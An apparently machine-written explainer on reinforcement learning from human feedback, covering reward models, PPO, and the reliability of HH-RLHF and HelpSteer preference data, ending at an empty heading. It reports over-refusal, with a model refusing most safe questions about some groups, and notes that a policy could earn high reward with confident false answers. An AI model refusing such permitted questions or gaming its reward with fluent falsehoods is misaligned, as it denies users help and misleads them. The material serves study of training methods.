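# Reinforcement learning from human feedback for helpful and harmless dialogue assistants

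## Background: how a helpful and harmless assistant is trained

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its output. People compare two responses to the same request and choose one. A second network learns to predict their choices, and the language model is trained further to produce responses that this network scores highly. The technique became widely known through ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in 2022. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it as one component of post-training, the work developers do on a model after its initial training on raw text. Two others are instruction tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the result. RLHF is used for qualities that are hard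 to write down as a test, such as whether an explanation is clear or a refusal is reasonable.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, is a detailed early account of the method in a general dialogue assistant. The researchers trained models with up to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) on separate sets of human choices about helpfulness and about harm.

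### Why a pretrained model is not yet an assistant

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in text drawn largely from the internet. Lambert gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large pretrained model. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model correctly continued with George W. Bush. But pretraining had not taught it to stop after answering, so it went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organisations, an internet gambling law and some calendar facts about 2009.

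Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, attribute the problem to the training objective, because predicting the next token of a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Making the model bigger does not remove this mismatch. InstructGPT is a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 fine-tuned on human feedback. Raters preferred the output of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to that of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples.

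The last figure suggests that a good prompt closes part of the gap. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) got assistant-like behaviour from pretrained models with a prompt of 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words long. They judged that without any prompt, the models would rarely keep to the format of a dialogue or end their turn in the right place. So a pretrained model can already produce much of what an assistant should, but it doesn't do so reliably.

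### What "helpful" and "harmless" mean here

Askell and colleagues proposed three criteria for an assistant: helpful, honest and harmless. A helpful assistant attempts the task clearly and concisely, asks for missing details, and redirects ill-informed requests, such as one for a website written in assembly language. A harmless assistant avoids offensive or discriminatory language, politely refuses to help with dangerous acts such as building a bomb, and takes care with advice that could have serious consequences. They added that judgements of harm vary between people, cultures and situations.

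Bai and colleagues mostly let crowdworkers, hired online to talk to the models, decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. Workers on the helpfulness task asked for help with any text-based task and chose the more helpful and honest of two responses. Workers on the harmlessness task tried to provoke bad behaviour, such as help with planning a bank robbery, and chose the *more harmful* response, which was then treated as the worse one. The researchers addressed honesty mainly by telling workers that lying is not helpful. They expected methods other than human feedback to work better for honesty.

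In these data, a "helpful" response is one that a crowdworker chose as the more helpful of two. The researchers thought this was enough to test a training technique, but said it does not settle how a deployed assistant should behave. Ouyang and colleagues give a similar warning about InstructGPT, which they say is trained to fit the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their raters and themselves, rather than any broader notion of human values.

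### From comparisons to a reward model

One prompt from the 2022 Anthropic work can illustrate the whole training procedure. A user asks for everything about fracking, having heard that it harms the environment but creates jobs, and Bai and colleagues print two answers. Answer A, from a trained model, describes how fracking injects water and chemicals into the ground at high pressure, then sets out the environmental objections and the economic case. In answer B, a professional writer admits to not knowing exactly how fracking works, mentions pollution and earthquakes, and gives a statistic on accidents that the researchers thought arguably misleading.

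When a crowdworker reads two responses to a prompt and picks one, the choice is recorded as a *comparison*: the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one. Developers could ask for scores out of ten instead, but in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) found that people give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. A rater can also rank several responses at once. Ouyang and colleagues showed their raters between four and nine responses, and a ranking of nine yields 36 comparisons.

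The *reward model*, which Bai and colleagues call a preference model, learns from these records. Developers take a language model, remove the final layer that outputs next-token probabilities, and put in its place a layer that outputs a single number. The network receives the prompt and a complete response and returns a score, r. For each comparison, training lowers the quantity

loss = −log[1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))]

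where A is the response the person chose. If A already scores one point above B, the loss is 0.31. If A scores one point below B, it is 1.31, and the correction to the network is larger. Over many thousands of comparisons the scores come to reflect whatever separates chosen responses from rejected ones, which may be accuracy, or tone, or length.

### What a gap in score predicts

The expression inside the logarithm is the Bradley–Terry rule, a statistical model from 1952 for turning pairwise choices into a scale:

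P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

If the fracking answers score 2 and 1, the exponent is −1 and the rule gives 1 / (1 + 0.368), so the model predicts that about 73% of choices would go to A.

The Elo system, devised for rating chess players, uses the same formula with a different unit. An Elo lead of D points predicts a win rate of 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)), so a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, and a 100-point lead means a win rate of 64%. Setting the two formulas equal shows that one point of reward is worth 400 / ln 10, or about 174, Elo points.

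| Gap in reward | Predicted preference for the higher-scoring response | Gap in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 87 |
| 1 | 73% | 174 |
| 2 | 88% | 347 |
| 3 | 95% | 521 |

Only the differences between scores are meaningful, because adding five to every score changes no prediction. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to choose a zero point, and they set the average score of their human-written examples to 0. Comparisons also pair responses to the same prompt, so they give no direct information about whether a response that scores 2 on the fracking question is better than one that scores 1 on a request for a poem.

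The rule also assumes that every response has a place on a single scale. If people choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, the rule implies that they choose A over C 88% of the time, because the gaps add up. A predicted 73% could mean either that people disagree with each other or that each person is a little erratic. Christiano and colleagues allowed for mistakes by assuming that raters answer at random 10% of the time. With that assumption, a one-point gap predicts 71%, and the prediction never exceeds 95%, however large the gap.

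### Training the model that writes

*Supervised fine-tuning* trains the language model to imitate example responses, such as a good human-written answer to the fracking question. It needs no reward model and usually comes first, because the fine-tuned model then generates responses for people to compare. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for this stage, and used the fine-tuned model as the starting point for both their reward model and reinforcement learning.

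Bai and colleagues instead used *context distillation*, which Askell and colleagues had introduced to make a model behave without a prompt as it would with one. Developers run the original model on a large body of text with the assistant prompt in front and record its next-token probabilities. They then train a copy to reproduce those probabilities without the prompt. This differs from training on the text of the prompt, as Askell and colleagues illustrate with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with that list in its prompt predicts 64 next, whereas a model fine-tuned on the list learns that such lists occur but does not predict 64 at the start of a new text.

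The next stage is reinforcement learning. From here on, the language model is called the *policy*, meaning a probability distribution over all possible responses to a prompt. The policy generates an answer to the fracking question, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more probable, while limiting how much the policy changes at each step. No person judges answers during this loop, so Bai and colleagues could run it on 137,000 prompts from their dataset and a further 369,000 that a language model had generated.

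A frozen copy of the starting model, the *reference model*, serves to measure how far the policy has moved. The measure is the *KL divergence*:

D_KL(policy ‖ reference) = Σ policy(y) × log[policy(y) / reference(y)]

summed over all responses y. Imagine that only two responses to the fracking question were possible and that the reference model gave each a probability of one half. A policy that still does so has a divergence of 0. If it moves to 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.37, and if it always gives the same answer, 0.69. Developers usually subtract a multiple of this quantity from the reward:

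total reward = r − λ × D_KL(policy ‖ reference)

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) wrote that the penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of response and keeps the policy's output similar to the text the reward model was trained on. The penalty's strength depends on λ. Bai and colleagues set λ to 0.001, and the divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty was typically less than 0.1. They suspected it was unnecessary.

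The reward model gives only finished responses a score, and that single number doesn't show which tokens raised or lowered it. Training therefore also uses a *value model*, which predicts the final reward from an unfinished response. If the prediction rises after a sentence on how fracking works, PPO can credit that sentence. Stiennon and colleagues initialised the value model from the reward model but kept its parameters separate from the policy's, because when the two shared parameters, early updates to the value model could damage the policy.

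### Producing a response

*Decoding* turns a trained policy's probabilities into a piece of text. The simplest method samples a token, appends it and repeats. The *temperature* controls how random the sampling is. If three candidates for the next token have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, the sampler uses those figures at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 they become about 78%, 20% and 2%, and at temperature 0 the sampler always picks the most likely token. Lower temperatures therefore make the same model's responses less varied.

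The reward model can help at this stage too. In *best-of-n* sampling, the policy produces n complete answers to the fracking question, the reward model scores them all, and the user sees only the top one. Bai and colleagues mostly used n = 16 with crowdworkers. Sampling was slow enough that the workers raised the matter, and the researchers increased their pay. Lambert (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Basics*, points out that best-of-n leaves the underlying model unchanged. Bai and colleagues call this method "rejection sampling", a term Lambert uses for fine-tuning the model on its own top-scoring responses. More elaborate searches, such as Monte Carlo tree search, score partial responses during generation and can use the value model to do so.

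### Origins

The method was first developed outside language. Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents on people's choices between video clips a second or two long. One robot learned to do backflips from 900 choices, which took less than an hour to collect. Stiennon and colleagues then applied the method to summarizing Reddit posts. People preferred their 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only been trained to imitate examples. Askell and colleagues later proposed training a general assistant, and in the spring of 2022 Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI and Bai and colleagues at Anthropic both published RLHF models for open-ended requests. Bai and colleagues also trained for harmlessness, which Ouyang and colleagues had not done.

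### What different kinds of evidence can show

Crowdworkers judge responses, the reward model learns to predict their judgements, and the policy learns from those predictions. Whether a higher reward means a better response depends on all three steps, and no single kind of study covers them all. Fresh human judgements of a model's output come closest to measuring quality, but they capture only what raters notice. Bai and colleagues warn that human feedback stops penalising errors once they become subtle enough. Tests on unseen comparisons show how often a reward model predicts people's choices among responses like those it trained on, but not how it scores the unusual responses that a policy may reach by optimising against it. To learn that, researchers have to track both reward and human judgement during optimisation and see where they diverge.

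Training experiments can establish causes because researchers can vary one ingredient and hold the rest fixed, but only for the models and data they tried. Decoding experiments keep the policy fixed and vary the search, which separates the effect of pursuing a high score from the effect of changing the model. Mathematical results on the variety of responses describe what optimising a reward must do under stated assumptions, which actual training may not meet. Diversity measurements record what happened in a given case, but a count of repeated phrases can miss ten differently worded answers that all make the same point. Observations of deployed assistants capture what users encounter, but they are the hardest to attribute to RLHF because a company may change the data, the training and the decoding between releases.

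## Human judgements: how the comparisons were collected and how reliable they are

HH-RLHF (the "HH" stands for "helpful and harmless") is the dataset of comparisons that Anthropic released from its 2022 work. It became a standard resource for other researchers. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) report in *Beyond the Safety Bundle* that it has been cited more than 1,000 times and used to train more than 200 models, so any weakness in the original choices has spread to much later work.

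### The chat interface

Crowdworkers wrote to the models in a chat window and picked one of two replies at each turn. The conversation continued from the reply they picked, and a typical conversation produced about four comparisons. The two replies could come from the same model or from different ones. Workers also marked how strong their preference was. Bai and colleagues discarded comparisons with the weakest mark, so the dataset contains no ties, and gave all the others equal weight.

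Workers on the helpfulness task had detailed instructions to reward thoughtful, honest and reasonable attempts to help. One example concerned the price of a flight from Dallas to Atlanta. Because the assistant had no internet access, "$317" was a terrible answer. In a good answer, the assistant admitted that it couldn't look up the price and estimated a few hundred dollars. Workers were also told to check specific claims and to be very suspicious of web links, which the model often made up.

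On the harmlessness task, also called red-teaming, workers picked the more harmful reply at every turn, so the conversations tended to become more harmful as they went on. The researchers chose this design so that workers could trick a model completely, which suited their other research on harm, but they came to believe that it made training a model to be both helpful and harmless more difficult. The meaning of "harmful" was also loose. Partway through the project, the researchers suggested that workers ask the model why machine screws are important when cooking pasta, to see whether it would contradict them. They also suggested counting factual errors about vital information as harmful.

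### The workers

Bai and colleagues began with US-based workers who held the "Masters" qualification on Mechanical Turk (MTurk), Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. About 20 of them produced roughly 80% of the data. The researchers read the workers' conversations and kept working with those who wrote sophisticated and varied dialogues. They also hired people through Upwork, a freelancing site where they could pay by the hour. This gave them about 30 "select" workers, who received the high-priority tasks and were in daily contact with the researchers. A larger pool of MTurk workers mostly did red-teaming.

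Twenty-eight select workers answered an anonymous survey. Nineteen were white, 20 had at least a college degree, and none was over 54. Of the 115 respondents from the larger pool, 94 were white.

The researchers never filtered workers by the quality of their choices. They conjectured that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations would also be good judges. The usual check is to label a small set of items carefully, give them to every worker and see whose answers match the labels. This was hard to do because each worker compared different replies in a different conversation, and the models kept changing. The researchers tried having workers review each other's conversations, but workers who often raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores, since the replies were harder to tell apart. Filtering on agreement could have removed some of the most useful contributors.

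### Three batches of comparisons

The data fall into three batches according to which models wrote the responses.

| Batch | Source of the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | A 52-billion-parameter model after context distillation | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Best-of-n | A context-distilled model of the same size, with a reward model choosing from usually 16 samples | 52,000 | 2,000 |
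| Online | A succession of RLHF-trained models, updated roughly weekly for about five weeks | 22,000 | None |

The researchers trained the reward model for the best-of-n batch on the base batch, and collected the online batch during an experiment in retraining on fresh comparisons. In the online phase, Upwork workers could also edit a reply, and the researchers recorded the edited version as better than the original. These edits affected less than 10% of the online data.

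The helpfulness comparisons therefore cover the whole range of models, including the best ones, while nearly all the harmlessness comparisons show how the earliest model behaved under attack, before any reinforcement learning.

### How often people agreed

Bai and colleagues checked the labels afterwards by judging about 320 test comparisons themselves. They agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The sample size gives a margin of error of about five percentage points either way. They called this agreement poor compared with the earlier work on summaries and on InstructGPT.

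How many wrong labels this implies depends on who made the mistakes. Suppose that every comparison has a right answer and that two people each find it with probability q, independently of each other. They then agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)²

and agreement of 63% means that q is about 0.75, so each person is wrong about a quarter of the time. If the researchers were always right, the workers would be wrong 37% of the time. If many pairs of replies were equally good, much of the disagreement would involve no error at all.

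The sample may also have been unusually hard, since the reward model was several percentage points less accurate on it than on the full test set. The largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, even though it had learned from the crowdworkers' choices. A plausible reason is that fitting one model to many choices averages out some individual mistakes.

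Averaging judgements doesn't correct mistakes that people share. Bai and colleagues report that workers often preferred responses with web links that did not work. The researchers had not expected much fact-checking, but dead links are among the easiest falsehoods to detect, and the instructions had warned about them. A reward model trained on such choices may learn to score responses higher for including invented links.

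### Estimates of wrong labels

Later estimates of the share of wrong labels in HH-RLHF range from about 15% to 39%. The most detailed audit is by Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*. The public version they used has 160,800 training pairs and 8,552 test pairs, slightly more than the total of the batches above. For each pair, they measured the probability a language model gave the recorded choice before and after it read a similar pair from the dataset. They repeated this with 15 similar pairs and flagged the records whose probabilities shifted most unusually. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then compared each flagged record with the similar pair that contradicted it most.

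Gemini judged the flagged record to be mislabelled in 32.4% of the training cases. For records picked at random, the figure was 14.9% in the training data and 18.4% in the test data. The random samples better indicate overall noise, but no person relabelled the records, and other models often disagreed with Gemini. When Song and colleagues also gave the test cases to models from Meta and Anthropic, all three models agreed only 48% of the time. Gemini alone had confirmed 191 test errors, while at least two models supported 118 and all three supported 38. The models differed mainly in their threshold for calling a label wrong.

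Retraining gives some independent support for the corrections. Song and colleagues reversed or deleted the confirmed errors in the training data, and the retrained model's accuracy on the original test labels rose from 68.5% to 69.0%. *RLTHF* (2025) describes a cruder experiment that flipped the 25% of HH-RLHF labels that differed from a model's labels. A language model trained on the altered dataset improved more than one trained on the original. This suggests the flips corrected more mistakes than they introduced, though many of the flipped labels may have been right originally.

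*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) gives the highest estimate of label noise in HH-RLHF, at 39%. It also estimates 3.6% for HelpSteer, an early NVIDIA dataset, and 48% for SHP, a dataset drawn from online forums. Labels that were wrong 48% of the time would be barely better than coin tosses, so some of the estimated noise may be close calls rather than errors.

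Many of the comparisons in HH-RLHF appear to be close calls. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reversed a growing share of the labels in several datasets and trained reward models on the results. The models' predictions moved towards 50% faster for HH-RLHF and one other dataset than for the rest. This could mean that HH-RLHF was noisier to begin with, but the paper also found that it contains many more pairs of similar responses. When two responses are nearly the same, a person's choice can be almost arbitrary without being a mistake.

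### Preferred responses that are still harmful

A label can also be correct and the preferred response still be bad. Chehbouni and colleagues took a random tenth of the 42,000 preferred responses in the harmlessness data and sorted these roughly 4,200 conversations by hand. They found that:

- 11.8% were acceptable, because the assistant refused on safety grounds or explained why the request was harmful;
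- 44.5% were unhelpful, because the assistant produced nonsense, repeated the question or failed to understand it;
- 43.7% were harmful, and had won only because the alternative was worse.

These are the auditors' own judgements, and they labelled each conversation only once, so agreement between auditors can't be measured. Their categories also fit some conversations badly. For example, one worker tried to provoke harm by asking what the assistant would write if it were eating alphabet soup, and a good reply would answer that question rather than refuse it. Even so, a large share of harmful responses is to be expected when people attack an early model and can only choose between its two replies. Each comparison records which reply is less bad, but not whether both are unacceptable, so the reward model can't learn that from it.

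The audit also found that the two halves of the dataset mention some groups at different rates, which could mislead a model. Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmlessness prompts, while "old", "young" and "American" appear more often in the helpfulness prompts. Chehbouni and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large, a small older model, on the full dataset and gave it safe questions about different groups. It refused 92% of the questions about African Americans and 30% of those about young people. When they removed every prompt that contained one of 50 identity terms and trained again, refusals fell for almost all of the terms. They detected refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", so they may also have counted apologies for not understanding the question as refusals.

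### HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference

Clear definitions and training can help people judge the same texts much more consistently. For *Value Imprint* (2024), five researchers classified 6,501 HH-RLHF preferences by the human values they expressed. After several rounds of discussion and practice, they reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Identifying values may be easier than deciding which response is better, but NVIDIA's newer datasets take a similar approach to preferences, with long guidelines and several annotators for each comparison.

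For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), the data company Scale AI assigned each pair of responses to three to five annotators. They rated each response separately, then said whether one was slightly better, better or much better than the other, and explained why in writing. They could not declare a tie, but they could say that neither response was valid.

The researchers recorded each preference as a number from −3 to 3 and kept the three most similar answers for each pair. If these still differed by more than two points, they dropped the pair. For example, if four annotators answered −3, −1, 2 and 3, the closest three would be −1, 2 and 3, which span four points, so they would drop the pair. This rule removed 10% of the pairs. The researchers also dropped the 22% of remaining pairs whose average rounded to zero, which left 7,118.

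The researchers measured agreement with a weighted form of Cohen's kappa, which runs from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement and gives larger disagreements more weight. Kappa was 0.489 for the raw answers, 0.843 after they removed outliers and disputed pairs, and 0.878 after they also removed near-ties. Most of that rise comes from discarding disagreement, so the raw figure is the better guide to how often people agree about a typical pair. Even the raw figure suggests better agreement than in HH-RLHF, where 63% agreement on a two-way choice corresponds to an unweighted kappa of about 0.26, although the HH-RLHF figure compares researchers with workers and ignores strength of preference.

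*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to science, programming and languages other than English. Science annotators needed a relevant degree, and programming annotators needed experience as software engineers. They could search the web to check facts but could not use AI tools.

| | HH-RLHF | HelpSteer2-Preference | HelpSteer3-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | About 162,000 comparisons | 7,118 comparisons, after filtering | 40,476 comparisons, including ties after averaging |
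| Judgements per comparison | One | Usually three to five | Three to five |
| Annotators | About 30 select workers and a larger pool, mostly from MTurk | Hired through Scale AI | More than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions |
| Languages | English | English | English and 13 others, plus 14 programming languages |
| Agreement | 63% between researchers and workers | Kappa of 0.489 before filtering, 0.878 after | Kappa of 0.890 after filtering |

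The HelpSteer3 guidelines leave less to annotators' intuition than Anthropic's did. They put overall helpfulness first, then correctness, then clarity, and they tell annotators who consider two responses tied to slightly prefer the shorter one. A reward model trained on these data therefore partly learns NVIDIA's policy. The guidelines also exclude requests for unsafe content and for medical, legal or financial advice, even when the user wants the material for a novel. HelpSteer3-Preference therefore provides evidence about helpfulness but little about how an assistant should handle dangerous requests.

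Better procedures did not remove factual errors. Song and colleagues also examined the ratings in HelpSteer2, which came from the same annotation project as the preferences. They searched for responses that had the top helpfulness score but shared a flaw with a similar, low-scoring response. Gemini confirmed such a contradiction in 18 of 70 flagged pairs and 4 of 70 control pairs. The flaws included invented citations and wrong dates, so people had rewarded responses that looked right, as they had with the dead links in HH-RLHF.

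### Stable preferences and different populations

Reliability depends on each person's consistency as well as on agreement between people, because one person may answer the same question differently on another day. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied this consistency in two datasets with 100-point scales. In PRISM, where people rated chatbot responses, one annotator rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful a prompt was, one annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version of it. Across three sets of equivalent prompts, 16.7% of paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

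These inconsistencies shifted the overall results. In PluriHarms, the less consistent annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent ones. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

Ratings of this kind are probably less stable than comparisons, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people are likely to have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. They are concerned with questions of value, such as whether a neutral answer about a controversial celebrity is balanced or evasive. In more widely used datasets, the same person rarely judges the same output twice, so researchers cannot check how stable those choices were.

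Annotators can also be consistent in their own judgements but interpret the criteria differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another emotionally supportive, so a different population might make different choices. The annotators for HH-RLHF were mostly American MTurk workers. Those for HelpSteer3-Preference came from far more countries, but 85% of the annotators for its general questions were in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada. In its programming section, the largest groups were in the United States, India and Egypt.

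## Tests of reward models on comparisons they have not seen

Developers test what a reward model has learned from such choices by holding some comparisons back from training and checking how often the model gives the chosen response the higher score. This share is the model's *accuracy*, and guessing would give 50%. Some human labels are wrong, so even a faultless model would score below 100%. If 15% of the test labels were wrong, it would score 85%.

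### From language model to reward model

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers that summarises the text so far, and uses the latest list to predict the next token. A reward model reduces the final token's list to a single number, the score, which can therefore depend on the whole conversation, although training compares only the last response. Wang and colleagues built the HelpSteer2-Preference reward models this way, applying one linear layer to the list for the token that marks the end of the response.

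Askell and colleagues found that accuracy improved when they added a special end marker to every text and read the model's score at that marker. They suggested that this helps because one or two extra words can reverse the meaning of a passage, and because without the marker the model must also predict whether and how the text continues.

Researchers usually write the training loss from the background section as

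loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

In the question about the price of a flight from Dallas to Atlanta, the worker chose the reply in which the assistant admits it cannot look up the fare over the one in which it invents "$317". If the model gives the chosen reply 1.5 and the other −0.5, the gap is 2, σ(2) is 0.88, and the loss is 0.13. If the scores were swapped, the gap would be −2, σ(−2) would be 0.12, and the loss would be 2.13.

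The strength of the correction is 1 − σ(gap), the probability the model gave to the option the worker did not choose. It is 0.12 for the correctly ranked pair and 0.88 for the wrongly ranked one, so the second pair changes the scores about seven times as strongly. The same rule applies to wrong labels, so if the worker had clicked on "$317" by mistake, a model that had ranked the pair sensibly would receive the large correction in the wrong direction.

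This loss ignores how strongly the person preferred the response. Wang and colleagues compared two ways of using the strengths in HelpSteer2-Preference, written here as m and running from 1 to 3:

- The margin loss, −log σ(gap − m), asks for a wider gap when the preference is stronger.
- The scaled loss, −m log σ(gap), counts a strong preference up to three times.

When annotators marked a response "much better" and the reward model already scores it 2 points higher than the alternative, the margin loss is 1.31 and the scaled loss is 0.38. On RewardBench, a public set of 2,985 comparisons, models trained with the plain and margin losses both scored 91.5%, and the model trained with the scaled loss scored 92.7%, only 1.2 points higher. A model trained to predict annotators' helpfulness ratings scored 93.0%, and training it further with the scaled loss raised its score to 93.7%.

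### The 2022 recipe

Bai and colleagues trained reward models with 13 million, 42 million, 197 million, 810 million, 2.7 billion, 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. After ordinary language pretraining, they trained each model on comparisons gathered from the internet, then made one pass over the crowdworkers' choices. They stopped at one pass to limit overfitting.

The middle stage, *preference model pretraining*, makes up for the small amount of human data. Askell and colleagues had assembled about 8.3 million pairs for it from three sources:

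- **StackExchange** (5.8 million pairs): two answers to the same question, ranked by upvotes, with a bonus for the answer the questioner accepted.
- **Wikipedia** (1.4 million): a section before and after an editor reverted suspected vandalism, with the restored version counted as better.
- **Reddit** (1.1 million): two comment threads that differ only in the last comment, ranked by upvotes.

Upvotes are a crude measure of quality, but pretraining on comparisons based on them greatly reduced the number of human comparisons that large models needed afterwards. Askell and colleagues tested this with 500 and 5,000 comparisons on tasks such as judging summaries. The models transferred better when the researchers turned each ranking into separate judgements of good and bad, probably because later training often had to undo a learned ranking. Unless the models also kept learning to predict the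 text of the better item, the pretraining often made them perform worse. The researchers suspected that the models were picking up trivial cues such as length.

### Accuracy, model size and data

For reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons, Bai and colleagues fitted a formula to the results:

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10^11) + 0.015 log(D / (8 × 10^4))

Here P is the number of parameters and D is the number of comparisons. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 80,000 comparisons would get 72% of new comparisons right. The paper doesn't give the base of the logarithm. If it is the natural logarithm, doubling the number of comparisons adds about one percentage point, and doubling the number of parameters adds about half a point. With base 10, both gains are less than half as large.

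Either way, multiplying the data by some factor helps about twice as much as multiplying the parameters by the same factor. Both gains are slow. Even with natural logarithms, the 4,000-fold increase in parameters from the smallest model to the largest adds less than six points.

The formula describes one dataset and may not carry over to others. When the researchers trained on comparisons of summaries, accuracy jumped at a model size somewhere between a few hundred million and a few billion parameters. They noted that a 6-billion-parameter model had written the summaries, which might be connected to the jump. Results were also less regular on the mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data than on helpfulness data alone.

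### Calibration and the hardest comparisons

Accuracy depends only on which response scored higher, while *calibration* also depends on the size of the gap between the two scores. A reward model is well calibrated if people choose the higher-scoring response as often as the Bradley–Terry rule predicts from that gap.

Bai and colleagues found that models trained only on helpfulness data were very well calibrated on unseen comparisons. Models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly under-confident, as people preferred the higher-scoring response more often than the difference in scores predicted. These results are encouraging because reinforcement learning uses the scores as the reward. A one-point rise should predictably increase how often people prefer the policy's responses, but only for responses similar to those tested and scores in the same range.

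When the researchers tested the reward models only on pairs in which both responses scored above some threshold, accuracy fell as they raised the threshold. The three batches of helpfulness data show the same pattern. The final reward model was right on 74% of test comparisons from the base batch, 70% from the best-of-n batch and 67% from the online batch, which had the best responses.

Bai and colleagues gave three explanations for why reward models are less accurate at comparing two good answers. Telling such answers apart may take more ability, the training data contained few excellent answers, and two high-scoring answers have similar scores, which makes any pair harder to rank. The last explanation would apply even to an excellent reward model. The reward therefore becomes a weaker guide as the policy improves, so the researchers kept collecting comparisons from their newest policies.

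### Polished falsehoods

Bai and colleagues also tested their reward model on comparisons that Askell and colleagues had written to test for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, because accuracy on held-out choices doesn't show whether the workers chose well. The model chose the intended response 86% of the time. Google researchers had reported a mean human score of 75% on the same set. The intended responses reflect Anthropic's view of good behaviour, so some of the answers counted as human errors may be disagreements with that view.

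The reward model was confidently wrong on three of the comparisons, all of which concerned honesty. In the worst case, the user asked how US presidential elections work. In the better response, the assistant admitted that it didn't know and suggested a Google search. In the worse one, it claimed to have done the search and gave a fluent account of the Electoral College, but said that there were 270 electors and that at least 250 were needed to win, when there are 538 and 270 are needed. The reward model strongly favoured the fluent answer.

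Bai and colleagues pointed out that Anthropic staff had written the false answer, whereas the reward model had been trained only on text written by models, so the example may have been unlike its training data. The crowdworkers' preference for responses with dead links suggests that the reward model may also have learned from them to rate a detailed, confident answer above an admission of ignorance. In either case, a policy could earn a high reward by giving confident false answers.

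The models did better on another outside test, Bot Adversarial Dialogues, which contains conversations in which people had labelled a chatbot's replies as harmful or not. The models gave the harmful replies significantly lower scores, even though the chatbot was probably quite different from Anthropic's.

### Current benchmarks

Researchers now usually compare reward models on shared benchmarks. RewardBench, released in 2024, covers ordinary chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. Its results showed how much the training data matter. Wang and colleagues cite earlier results in which Meta's Llama-3-70B scored no more than 60% on the harder chat questions when trained on HH-RLHF, but above 80% when trained on HelpSteer2. Guessing gives 50%. The difference between the two datasets was far larger than any produced by changing the loss.

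By 2025 the best reward models scored above 90% on RewardBench. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder test with 1,865 prompts, most of them real user requests that had not appeared in earlier tests. For most prompts the reward model must pick the one good response out of four, so guessing gives 25%. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original. Scores on the two benchmarks also agreed less closely for other developers' models than for those the team had trained itself, a sign that developers may have been tuning their models to the first benchmark.

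The six parts of RewardBench 2 cover factual accuracy, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, precise instructions (such as answering without the letter "u") and *ties*. The ties questions have several equally good answers, as in "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring "red" over "green". If it does favour "red", reinforcement learning may train the policy to say "red" every time, which would make its responses less varied.

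Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a scalar reward model with only 8 billion parameters, had the highest average score in the results, at 84.1%. It scored 98.4% for staying on topic but 66.3% for following precise instructions. General chatbots prompted to act as judges did worse overall. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, averaged 79.5%, although it led clearly in mathematics.

Bai and colleagues' 2022 accuracies measure how well a model predicts a crowdworker's choice. Malik and colleagues' scores are mostly based on answers checked by a program, a vote among sampled answers or a pair of language models, followed in several parts by manual review. A high score on their test therefore indicates that a reward model can recognise correct and compliant answers, but is weaker evidence that it shares people's tastes.

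Other benchmarks test narrower abilities. RM-Bench checks whether a reward model judges a response by its content when its style would favor the opposite judgment. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) also lists Long-form RewardBench, which uses document-length responses and varies where the error appears. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether a reward model can follow one user's stated preferences when both responses have similar general quality.

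### Do benchmark scores predict usefulness?

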